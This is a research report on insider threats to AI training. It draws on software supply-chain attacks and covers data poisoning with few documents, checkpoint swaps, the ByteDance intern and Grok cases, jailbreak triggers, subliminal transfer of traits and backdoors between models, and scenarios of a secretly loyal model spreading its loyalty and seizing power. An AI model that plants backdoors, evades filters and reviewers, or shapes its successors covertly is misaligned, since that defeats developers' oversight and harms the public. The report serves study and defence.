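Attacks on established packages tend to end much sooner. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials. They run from 2018 to March 31, 2026, when an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a popular package for exchanging data over the web. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases. A rule against installing releases less than a day old would have blocked 36 of them, so the registries must have removed those 36 within about a day.

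Detection may well have improved, but comparing a median of 67 days with less than one day can't show by how much. Ohm and colleagues collected malicious packages of many kinds, whereas Santos-Grueiro chose well-documented takeovers of existing packages. A sudden malicious release of a widely used package also reaches many people at once, some of whom run security scanners. In some cases, Santos-Grueiro also had to infer details missing from the public reports.

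He also replayed a check available in the package manager pnpm, which compares the publication records of successive releases and can refuse a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. For example, it can refuse a release that someone uploaded by hand if earlier versions came from the project's automated build. The check flagged 17 of the malicious releases, but in 15 of those cases the attackers could have passed it by using access they already had to add the missing evidence.

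The check also blocked releases from honest maintainers. It rejected the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 14 of those failures came from a single security fix that maintainers had published by hand. Santos-Grueiro found no version of the rule that could tell a recent fix of this kind from an attack. The check is not meant to stop an attacker who controls the project's own build process, which is roughly the position the SolarWinds intruders held.

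### Waiting for someone else to notice

Because registries remove many malicious releases quickly, some projects now wait before accepting updates. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied this option in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. They found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted it in its first ten months or so. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days.

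Waiting a week would have been enough for most of the stolen-credential attacks in Santos-Grueiro's sample, but would have done little against the two modern cases, xz and SUNBURST. Valgrind first reported errors in xz on day nine, and SUNBURST stayed dormant for 12 to 14 days after installation.

Delaying an update also depends partly on other people installing it first. Tanaka and colleagues describe the delay as time for detection tools and community reports to identify a bad release. Scanners can inspect a package without installing it, so they would still work if every user waited. But Freund found the xz backdoor because he was already using the new version. If everyone had delayed the update by a month, he might have found the backdoor a month later too.

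### Only discovered attacks get counted

We can't tell from these figures how long a typical backdoor lasts, because they include only backdoors that somebody found. Suppose that people find half of all backdoors within a week and the other half after ten years. A researcher who counts the known cases at the end of the first year will conclude that every backdoor is found within a week. The Amazon password stealer had been available since 2021, but it could not have appeared in any such count before November 2024. The figures for attacks in 2025 and 2026 will also look short for some time, because the attacks that take longest to find have not been found yet.

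The share that defenders catch is just as hard to estimate. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a new scanner that flagged 233 packages on PyPI as malicious, of which 219 (94%) were missing from two widely used databases. PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed all 219. The databases therefore lacked many malicious packages, but 94% is not an estimate of the share that escapes notice, because registries remove the malicious packages they know about, so those still available to a scanner are bound to be mostly unknown.

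A scanner also finds mainly what its makers designed it to detect. About 94% of the malicious packages ran their code on installation, which is fairly conspicuous, so few would have been as hard to find as SUNBURST.

Some backdoors may have been found, reported and fixed as ordinary bugs, because a programmer can make a deliberate security flaw look like an honest mistake. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) estimates that ordinary vulnerabilities in npm packages take a median of about 71 months from the first vulnerable release to reach public databases. The most serious ones take about as long as the rest. A well-disguised deliberate flaw could plausibly last that long too.

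Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks they discover. In his testimony, Mandia listed fear of lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity. An employer that catches a dishonest engineer may prefer to dismiss the person privately, which would help explain why public examples like Tipton are scarce.

The bias can also make defences look worse than they are. When a reviewer rejects a malicious change or a build check stops a bad release, there may be no incident to report. Thompson's compiler, SolarWinds and xz became famous because the attackers got past the ordinary checks, so we can't infer from these three cases how many other attempts those checks stopped.

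## Where could an insider do the same in AI training, and has it happened?

An insider could tamper with an AI model at any stage, from collecting the data to releasing the weights. People with inside access have disrupted training runs and changed a public chatbot's instructions. There is no publicly documented case of an insider planting a covert loyalty in a model, but that is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

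### What each stage requires and leaves behind

The table pairs each stage of an AI pipeline with the software case it most resembles. Many of the traces exist only if the developer keeps the relevant records.

| What someone alters | Closest software case | Access needed | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages that a developer will collect | A malicious package in a public registry | None inside the company | The text, in the developer's stored copy of the data |
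| Stored datasets, or the filters that clean them | xz's test files | Permission to change the data or the filtering code | The added text, and an entry in the change log |
| Post-training examples and ratings | xz's test files | A job on the team or at a data supplier, or sometimes just a user account | The examples, and a note of who supplied them |
| Training code in the repository | Jia Tan's ifunc and Landlock changes | Permission to commit code | A readable change under a username |
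| Code or settings on the training machines | SolarWinds' file swap | A login to those machines | Nothing in the repository, but possibly a login record and an altered file |
| Checkpoints and final weights | SolarWinds' file swap | Permission to overwrite stored files | A hash that no longer matches |
| Instructions given to the finished model | Codecov's replaced file | Permission to change the live service | An altered text file, with the weights unchanged |

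Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping several of these records, including the source and date of each web page, a log of every change to a dataset, and signed hashes of checkpoints. They consider all defences in this area underdeveloped.

### Poisoned data among examples nobody reads

A reviewer could open poisoned training documents, just as anyone could open Jia Tan's test files, but would first have to find those documents among hundreds of millions of others.

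An insider could add such documents only with permission to change the dataset, which people who prepare data need for their ordinary work. Unlike SUNSPOT's replacement source file, the documents would remain as evidence if the developer kept the exact version of the dataset it trained on.

Evidence of this kind is most useful after someone has noticed the model misbehaving. Investigators would then have some idea what to search for, although Banerjee and Aarne list even this narrower search as an unsolved problem.

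### How little data can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Researchers used to assume so, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text.

The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each.

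Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

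The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents much more than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

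A reviewer who read only a sample of the data would probably miss so few documents. If the documents in the largest model's dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned an open model with eight billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present that the models would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The open model also performed about as well on standard tests as one without the backdoor, so its scores would not have revealed the tampering.

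However, a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish in response to one phrase is far from a secret loyalty. Even the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger tried to install was much harder to install than a fixed response.

Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

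Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This is reassuring about outsiders, but an insider who can write to the dataset doesn't face that difficulty.

### What filters can and cannot do

Developers use automated filters to remove bad data. In Banerjee and Aarne's illustration, a model trains on 100 trillion tokens and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If the attack needs 287,000 poisoned tokens to get past the filter, the attacker has to plant 287 million, which is only 0.00029% of the total.

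The calculation probably understates how well filters work against crude attacks. It assumes that a fixed share of the poisoned text always gets through, but 250 documents with the same trigger and similar gibberish resemble one another, so a filter that recognised one would probably recognise most of the rest. Filters are less effective against more careful attackers, and studies published in 2026 found that poisoned data can pass screening.

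Filters also hinder insiders less. An outsider has to guess what a company's filters look for, but some employees can read the filtering code, and a few can change it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep the code confidential and require several people to approve changes. They suggest testing the filters regularly with known bad samples, which would reveal whether someone had weakened them. Dividing the work among teams would keep any one person from knowing the whole system, though they admit this would slow work down and could make the filters worse.

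### Why post-training data may be easier for an insider

Post-training data is mostly private, so most outsiders can't access it, but Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less strictly than web data. Developers expect malicious text from strangers on the internet, but they may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

The two analysts are inferring how companies are likely to behave, and they cite no survey of actual practice. The inference is plausible because software developers made a similar mistake. They scrutinized Jia Tan's tarballs less than they would have scrutinized a stranger's patch, because Jia Tan was by then a trusted maintainer.

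An attacker doesn't always need inside access. Some companies train on users' ratings of their chatbots' answers, and Banerjee and Aarne note that a group of users could try to shift a model by getting it to give bad answers and rating them highly. Contractors are a more serious exception. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply examples for fine-tuning and that an attacker might infiltrate them, though researchers have studied the practicalities less than they have for web data. Such a contractor is an insider under the broad definition, but the AI company may not know who the person is.

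Post-training datasets are much smaller, which is one advantage for defenders. Somebody reading one conversation a minute could get through the 60,000 in Lamerton and Roger's training set in 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, which is expensive but possible. Where a program scores the model's answers, a reviewer would also have to check the scoring code.

### Jobs and checkpoints altered after review

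An insider could do the AI equivalent of SolarWinds' file swap by letting colleagues review the official code, settings or data, then changing the copies on the machines that run the training job. This requires a login to those machines, which many researchers have. Any evidence would be in the login records and, unless the attacker restored the originals, in the altered files.

Someone tampering with AI training would have more room for error than the SolarWinds attackers, who could not risk a failed build. Large training runs routinely crash and restart, as the Allen Institute's account of Olmo 3 shows, so staff have many innocent explanations for a failure before they suspect a colleague.

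Saved weights are another target. Banerjee and Aarne think crude damage to them is easy to detect. Setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise sharply increases the model's error, which developers record with each checkpoint. In a separate post, Banerjee adds that developers may not look at the information that would reveal an attack, and that he would not be surprised if companies in a hurry skipped these checks.

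The checks are also better at detecting damage than backdoors. If someone trained a checkpoint a little further on poisoned examples, its ordinary performance might hardly change. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about this kind of replacement, in which an attacker prepares a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. No check on the official training data would then detect the poisoning. A hash of the model recorded when training ended would reveal the swap, provided the attacker could not alter that record and somebody checked the model against it before release.

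### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of an insider interfering with AI training occurred at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In October 2024, after rumours spread online, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. It said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to its statement as quoted in English by Futurism. Chen reports in the *South China Morning Post* that ByteDance called online accounts of the damage exaggerated. The company said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

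ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A court awarded the company 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026.

That month, the intern gave his account in a podcast interview, and former colleagues responded with a long statement that contradicts him on nearly every point. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), compares the two versions. An earlier Phoenix article, *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), gives the wording of the notice that ByteDance sent its staff in November 2024. The colleagues' starting date comes from 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026).

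| Account | When it happened | What he did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June and July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to attack the team's training jobs | Unhappy with how the team shared out resources |
| Former colleagues | March to July 2024 | Altered the training software and made the results look like random faults | Not stated |
| The intern | About ten days | Stopped or froze another intern's programs by hand, about five times | Objected to how that intern treated others |

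The colleagues say the interference began in a small research project that used no more than 100 processors and later spread to Goku, a much larger project to build a video-generating model. From May to July, Goku's training kept going wrong. The team read logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on different machines, but the faults came and went, so nobody could be sure that a fix had worked. When only a few machines out of many show faults, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. According to the statement, the intern took part in the meetings where the team tried to find the cause.

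The team found the cause by accident on July 30. While looking into another failure, someone noticed that one machine's copy of PyTorch, the team's standard software library for training, contained changes that did not look like normal development work. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The next day, colleagues found more code in the intern's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training.

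凤凰网 checked the backgrounds of three people who had signed the statement and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper. That supports their claim to have been there but does not verify their account of what happened. The intern admits interfering with one colleague's experiments but denies affecting other people's research.

The colleagues' account closely resembles SolarWinds. Someone changed the code on a machine, so reviewing the team's repository would not have caught it, and engineers investigated for months without suspecting tampering. If ByteDance's dates are right, the interference lasted two months at most. Either way, once someone had a reason to check the login records, they identified a suspect almost immediately.

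The case shows that a junior person with ordinary access could disrupt training at a major AI company, but not that he could have planted a backdoor unnoticed, since nobody accuses him of trying. It is also weak evidence of how long a backdoor would have lasted. The team kept searching because its training kept failing, and a backdoor that didn't disrupt training would have given it no reason to search.

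The colleagues also accuse the intern of something closer to a model swap. He was responsible for an image-generating model that his project was training on more than 1,000 processors, and he set up a version for teammates to try. The colleagues say they later worked out that this version was really PixArt, a free model that other researchers had released. They also say his set-up secretly added a word to every request, so that the same request would produce a different picture on PixArt. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to this accusation when 凤凰网 published its report.

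If the accusation is true, experienced researchers tested a model without realising it was the wrong one. Comparing the running model's hash with that of the project's latest checkpoint would have shown within minutes whether they had the right model.

In a newer Chinese case, an engineer surnamed Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months and had to pay his company about 204,000 yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026). Prosecutors publicised the case in August 2026, calling it Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model. According to the headline, he deleted data. This is open destruction, which an employer notices because something is missing, so the case provides no evidence about hidden behaviour in a model that still works.

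### The change to Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

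This is the clearest public example of someone inside an AI company bypassing review to change what a model tells the public. But the person changed the written instructions that the model receives with each question, not the training or the weights. The company could therefore find the change by reading a text file and undo it by restoring the old version. If someone trained a disposition into the weights, the company would have no such text to read.

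The change was also clumsy, and users noticed it within hours because Grok raised the subject in conversations about other things. If the instruction had applied only to a few users or an uncommon question, it might have lasted much longer, although anyone who read the file would still have seen it. xAI did not publicly name the person or explain the motive, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a personal act or something a senior figure had wanted.

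### Did planted text reach DeepSeek's training data?

Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case as proof that attacks on AI models through their data are already happening. They write that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Pliny is well known for publishing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

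*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), the original account, describes a prompt that asked R1 to look up what Pliny had written about freeing AI models and then to free itself. R1 dropped its restrictions, although it had no internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have been trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

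The missing internet connection rules out a live web search as the explanation. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar case in which Pliny got an Alibaba model to misbehave by having it search the web and find his instructions, so that attack did not depend on the model's training.

The argument that Pliny the Liberator's text created a backdoor in R1 is incomplete. Nobody outside DeepSeek has inspected the training data, and neither Figueroa nor Pliny quotes any confirmation from the company. The data probably included discussion of Pliny, who was well known online, but R1 might have obeyed any prompt that asked it to imitate a famous jailbreaker. A simple test would be to repeat the request with an invented name and see whether it still worked.

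It is also doubtful that anyone meant to poison the training data. Banerjee describes a similar case, in which typing an exclamation mark followed by Pliny's name was enough to remove Grok 4's safeguards. He calls that backdoor an inadvertent result of training on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and says there is no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. His joint report is less careful in interpreting the DeepSeek case. The two cases suggest that public text can produce something like a trigger by accident. Neither involved an insider, and in both the trigger was easy to guess and its inventor advertised it.

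Evidence for deliberate poisoning on a larger scale is weaker still. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, has published millions of articles that seem designed for AI companies to collect. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles have changed how models behave. Chatbots sometimes cite the sites, but mostly when a live search on an obscure topic turns up little else.

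### Compromised machine-learning packages

AI developers train models with open-source packages that other people maintain, and attackers have compromised some of these packages. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a component of PyTorch. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could get the malicious package instead of the real component. It copied private files and login keys from their machines.

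Two years later, attackers exploited the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular package for training and running image-recognition models. They published versions that mined cryptocurrency on customers' machines. As with xz and SolarWinds, the malicious code was in the published package but not in the repository. In March 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM connects programs to many companies' AI models.

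These attackers wanted credentials or computing power, and there is no public sign that they altered anyone's model. But their code ran with the same access as the legitimate package, which on a training machine could include the data and checkpoints. Stolen keys could also let an outsider log in with a staff member's access.

### Why the lack of a known case proves little

The published surveys contain no example of an insider planting a covert loyalty. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, presents four representative cases of data poisoning: a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be offensive, manipulated entries in public datasets, the Pravda network, and altered data in research on a blood-thinning drug. None involves an insider at an AI developer.

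The insider cases that became public all had conspicuous symptoms: training jobs failed, data disappeared, or a chatbot started talking about South Africa for no apparent reason. A well-made secret loyalty would produce no such symptoms, especially if it stayed inactive until a rare trigger appeared. Banerjee points out that this secrecy limits the harm an attacker can do, because a backdoor that responds only to an obscure phrase affects only the few places where the phrase appears. A backdoor with a broader trigger would do more harm, but he thinks testers would quite plausibly find it before release.

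Even a company that found a loyalty might not disclose it, because victims of attacks have reason to keep quiet. The public probably heard of the ByteDance case only because rumours forced the company to respond.

The lack of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Suppose a planted loyalty would have a one-in-ten chance of having become public by now. Someone who initially thought it 20% likely that one existed should then lower that estimate only to about 18%. If the chance of discovery were nine in ten, they should lower it to about 2%. Nobody knows the real chance, but one in ten seems closer because inspecting a model for hidden behaviour is still difficult.

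The limits of current models and methods are a better reason to doubt that a sophisticated loyalty is already in use. Banerjee and Aarne point to these limits, as do Lamerton and Roger. This reason will weaken as models improve, and it does not apply to simple backdoors. Researchers have installed simple backdoors many times, and an insider with access to post-training data could probably install one today.

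## Can a hidden behaviour pass from one model to the next?

Thompson's backdoor survived every rebuild because each compiler built the next one. A loyalty planted in an AI model would vanish when the developer replaced that model, unless the old model passed it on. Whether it could do so is now a practical question, because models do much of the work of making their successors. They write and filter training data, score the answers of models in training, and write code.

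*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects public figures on AI's role in AI development. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model.

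### Thompson's two conditions

Thompson's backdoor met two conditions: it recognised its target, and it copied itself exactly.

A model could meet the first condition more easily than the compiler did. Rewording one line of source could break Thompson's code, but a language model asked to prepare training data can usually infer from the request what the data is for. Even an ordinary compiler can recognise an AI model. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a blog post by security researchers, describes a compiler that detects whether the model it is compiling handles images or text, then inserts a suitable backdoor.

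A model that recognises its successor may not try to shape it. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues that defined what "I" meant, for example the model's weights or its goal. They then offered each model a copy of itself that would serve no useful purpose. The original models approved in 15% of answers, and those taught that they were their weights approved in 53%. Part of the increase was a general willingness to copy things, because approval for copying an unrelated system also rose, from 0% to 29%. When given control over a successor, the trained models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. The situations were imagined, and no model trained a successor.

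Copying a hidden behaviour exactly is much harder for a model than it was for Thompson's compiler. The compiler stored the text of its backdoor, but a model's disposition is spread through its weights, and the model cannot output the relevant part. An AI agent with access to the stored weights could copy the whole file, but that would be a checkpoint swap, which a hash check can reveal. Otherwise the agent has to teach its successor the behaviour, and teaching would not copy it exactly.

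### A preference passed through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait without any attempt to do so. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
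2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before, although the answers it trained on contain only numbers. In the original experiments, the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the teacher's answers, and every student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

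Training on lists of numbers might change a model's favourite animal for some unrelated reason, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among the answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. This greatly weakened the effect in one of OpenAI's models, so a few telltale numbers could not explain it. But the explanation may vary by model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, a family of small research models, 40–92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo only 5–36% did.

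Cloud and colleagues also found that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They explained this with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights are the shared starting weights plus a small change, *d*. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*, where *J* is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student begins with those starting weights and learns to match the teacher's outputs, its first small step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd*, which is the squared length of *Jd*, so it is never negative.

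So imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, cannot at first move the student away from the teacher, and will usually move it closer. This guarantee fails if the student has different starting weights, because its *J* is different and *d* no longer describes a meaningful change to its weights. Even with shared weights, the theorem gives only the direction of the first step, not how much of the trait the student will acquire.

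### Does the student need the same base model?

Several experiments in 2026 supported the original finding. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would pass between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, and found that none did. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, Qwen students named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training.

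Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and training data order, 19% did, with a median gain among those of 0.8 points. The figures between Pythia and OLMo were 14% and 2.5 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, at least in small models, but it is much more common and much stronger with one.

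Ordinary text seems to carry hidden behaviour between different models more easily than numbers do. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which Draganov and colleagues told a Google model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions briefly. They removed every overt reference to the country from the answers, then trained other companies' models on them. One of these models, GPT-4.1, became more favourable to the UK. The transfer still happened when a separate model rewrote every answer, and when the answers were screened by a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked.

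Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of a student's weights instead of training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues still found the effect when they updated all the weights. The effect also depends on the wording around a question. In one of Nief's tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the same system prompt (standing instructions) as in training, but in 13% with an empty one. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar sensitivity in models that handle images, where training only the first language layer slightly reversed the effect.

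The shared-base case sometimes occurs in practice, when developers train a base model on answers written by the finished assistant they made from it. A new model generation that starts from fresh weights is closer to the cases where transfer was weak.

### Can a trigger pass too?

A favourite animal is a simple trait, which Nature Asia's summary of the 2026 version of Cloud and colleagues' paper lists as one of the study's limitations. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested an actual backdoor. They trained teacher models to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The student models trained only on lists of numbers, with no names or French.

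The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with women's names. Their students did so on 23.5% of those prompts, and never on prompts with men's names or no names. The students had therefore learned part of the rule, including its trigger, from data in which no reviewer could have found the rule or the trigger. But individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, so an attacker could not have predicted how well the backdoor would work.

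The conditions also favoured transfer. Teacher and student shared a base model, and the researchers kept the half of the data most characteristic of the teacher. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the numbers it generated. A student trained only on those numbers needed 50 times as much data, peaked at 17.0% and then fell to 8.5%. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters for commercial training.

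### Grading and code

A model can influence a successor without writing any of its training text. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, which the student learned to match. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of them, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

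Much of this influence was fairly direct, however. The teacher gave higher probabilities to animal words even when the text contained none, and the effect fell sharply once the researchers excluded those words from the scores. Almost no effect remained between two sizes of Pythia. A developer who kept the scores could look for such a pattern. Many AI graders give only one mark per answer, which would convey far less than a full set of probabilities.

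Selecting from existing training data can be enough to pass a hidden behaviour to another model, without adding any false or malicious examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a biased model scores existing examples of preferred and rejected answers, and the researchers keep those that best fit its bias. Tang and colleagues report that preferences passed between model families this way.

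Code is different because it is readable. A model that writes training software produces source code, which goes into a repository under an account's name. Malicious code from a model would therefore be more like Jia Tan's commits to xz than like Thompson's backdoor. Reviewers could find it, although AI companies increasingly use models as reviewers.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that coding agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions can pass contamination to later versions, though not reliably. The models' weights never changed, so the contamination was in code and instructions that a person could have read.

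### Ten generations of copying

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on numbers the first model generated. They used that student to teach the next, and continued for ten generations. They ran the whole experiment three times.

The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, while the base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation, then declined more slowly, by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation, to 21.1% after ten.

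These three chains were not typical, because the researchers chose two of the starting teachers whose output often passed the filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words when asked for numbers, so little of its output passed and the trait died out. Every student also started from the same base model, whereas a real successor may be larger and have entirely new weights.

Thompson's backdoor did not weaken from one rebuild to the next, so subliminal learning fails his second condition. It doesn't need the first, because a teacher model leaves traces in whatever it writes, without having to identify the model that will be trained on it.

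A trait can remain inside a model after it disappears from the model's output. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements inside the models still showed a shift in the original teachers' direction.

### A model that shapes its successors on purpose

The January 2026 note from Forethought describes a scenario in which a model deliberately passes a hidden loyalty to its successors. A company's AI systems do nearly all of its research, and one model is secretly loyal to somebody. That model tampers with development so that later models share the loyalty, until all the company's superintelligent systems have it and eventually seize power for that person.

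In a second version, the loyalty stays inactive until a model reads a password. An insider puts the password into the company's code or a system prompt, and each copy of the model that reads it passes it to the copies it works with. Those copies then tamper with the next model's training. The password would spread among copies of one model like a computer worm, and the loyalty would pass to the next model like the backdoor in Thompson's compiler.

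A capable model could pass on a hidden loyalty without copying itself exactly, because it could test whether its successor had the loyalty and try another method if it did not. This would take skill, so the scenario depends heavily on future abilities. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, and that this requires much more capable systems than those of January 2026.

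The early steps in these scenarios have much more evidence behind them than the later ones.

| Step in the scenario | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Someone trains a loyalty into a model | Shown in small open models, for narrow loyalties |
| Models write data, grades and code for their successors | Common practice |
| A trait passes on by accident | Shown for preferences, and partly for a backdoor |
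| The trait lasts for many generations | Shown for one preference, which faded |
| A full loyalty passes to a new and more capable model | Projected |
| A model deliberately arranges this during real research | Projected |

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a "large" gap between favouring something and planning ahead out of loyalty to it. A model can name the UK as its favourite country without looking for ways to help the British government or to make its successor do so.

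The loyalty would also have to survive later training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who plants a loyalty nine months into a year-long training run. The remaining three months of legitimate training might remove it, so the attacker would have to teach the model to resist change, perhaps by pretending to have no loyalty during training. Inserting the loyalty at the end would avoid this, but companies keep training their models after release.

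Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar loop that needs no attacker, in which a misaligned model passes its misalignment to more capable successors. This "misalignment cycle" is also a projection, and they label their diagram of it as illustrative.

### What would diverse double-compiling become?

Training the successor twice would be the model equivalent of rebuilding a suspect compiler through an unrelated one. Both students would have the same base weights, questions and training code, but one would learn from the suspect teacher and the other from an independent one. The tester would then compare the students.

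Students trained by two different teachers would not match bit for bit, even if both teachers were honest. A compiler's source code determines what its output should be, but a question such as "How should I prepare for an interview?" has many good answers. The teachers would write different answers, so their students would end up with different weights. Training runs also vary for other reasons, so even the same teacher might not produce the same student twice.

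The tester would therefore have to compare behaviour statistically. If one student favours a certain politician in 3% of relevant answers and the other in 2%, the tester would need about 3,800 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Generating that many answers takes little compute, but the tester has to know to ask about that politician. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts, the tester would need about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

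A difference between two students might also be an accident of those two training runs, so the tester would need several students from each teacher. Tang and colleagues had several, and checked whether randomly relabelling them could produce equally large differences. With three students per teacher, there are only 20 ways to divide the six equally between the two teachers, so the suspect's three students would all score above the other three by chance one time in 20. Five students per teacher would reduce this to one in 252, but would require ten training runs, which would be extremely expensive for a large model.

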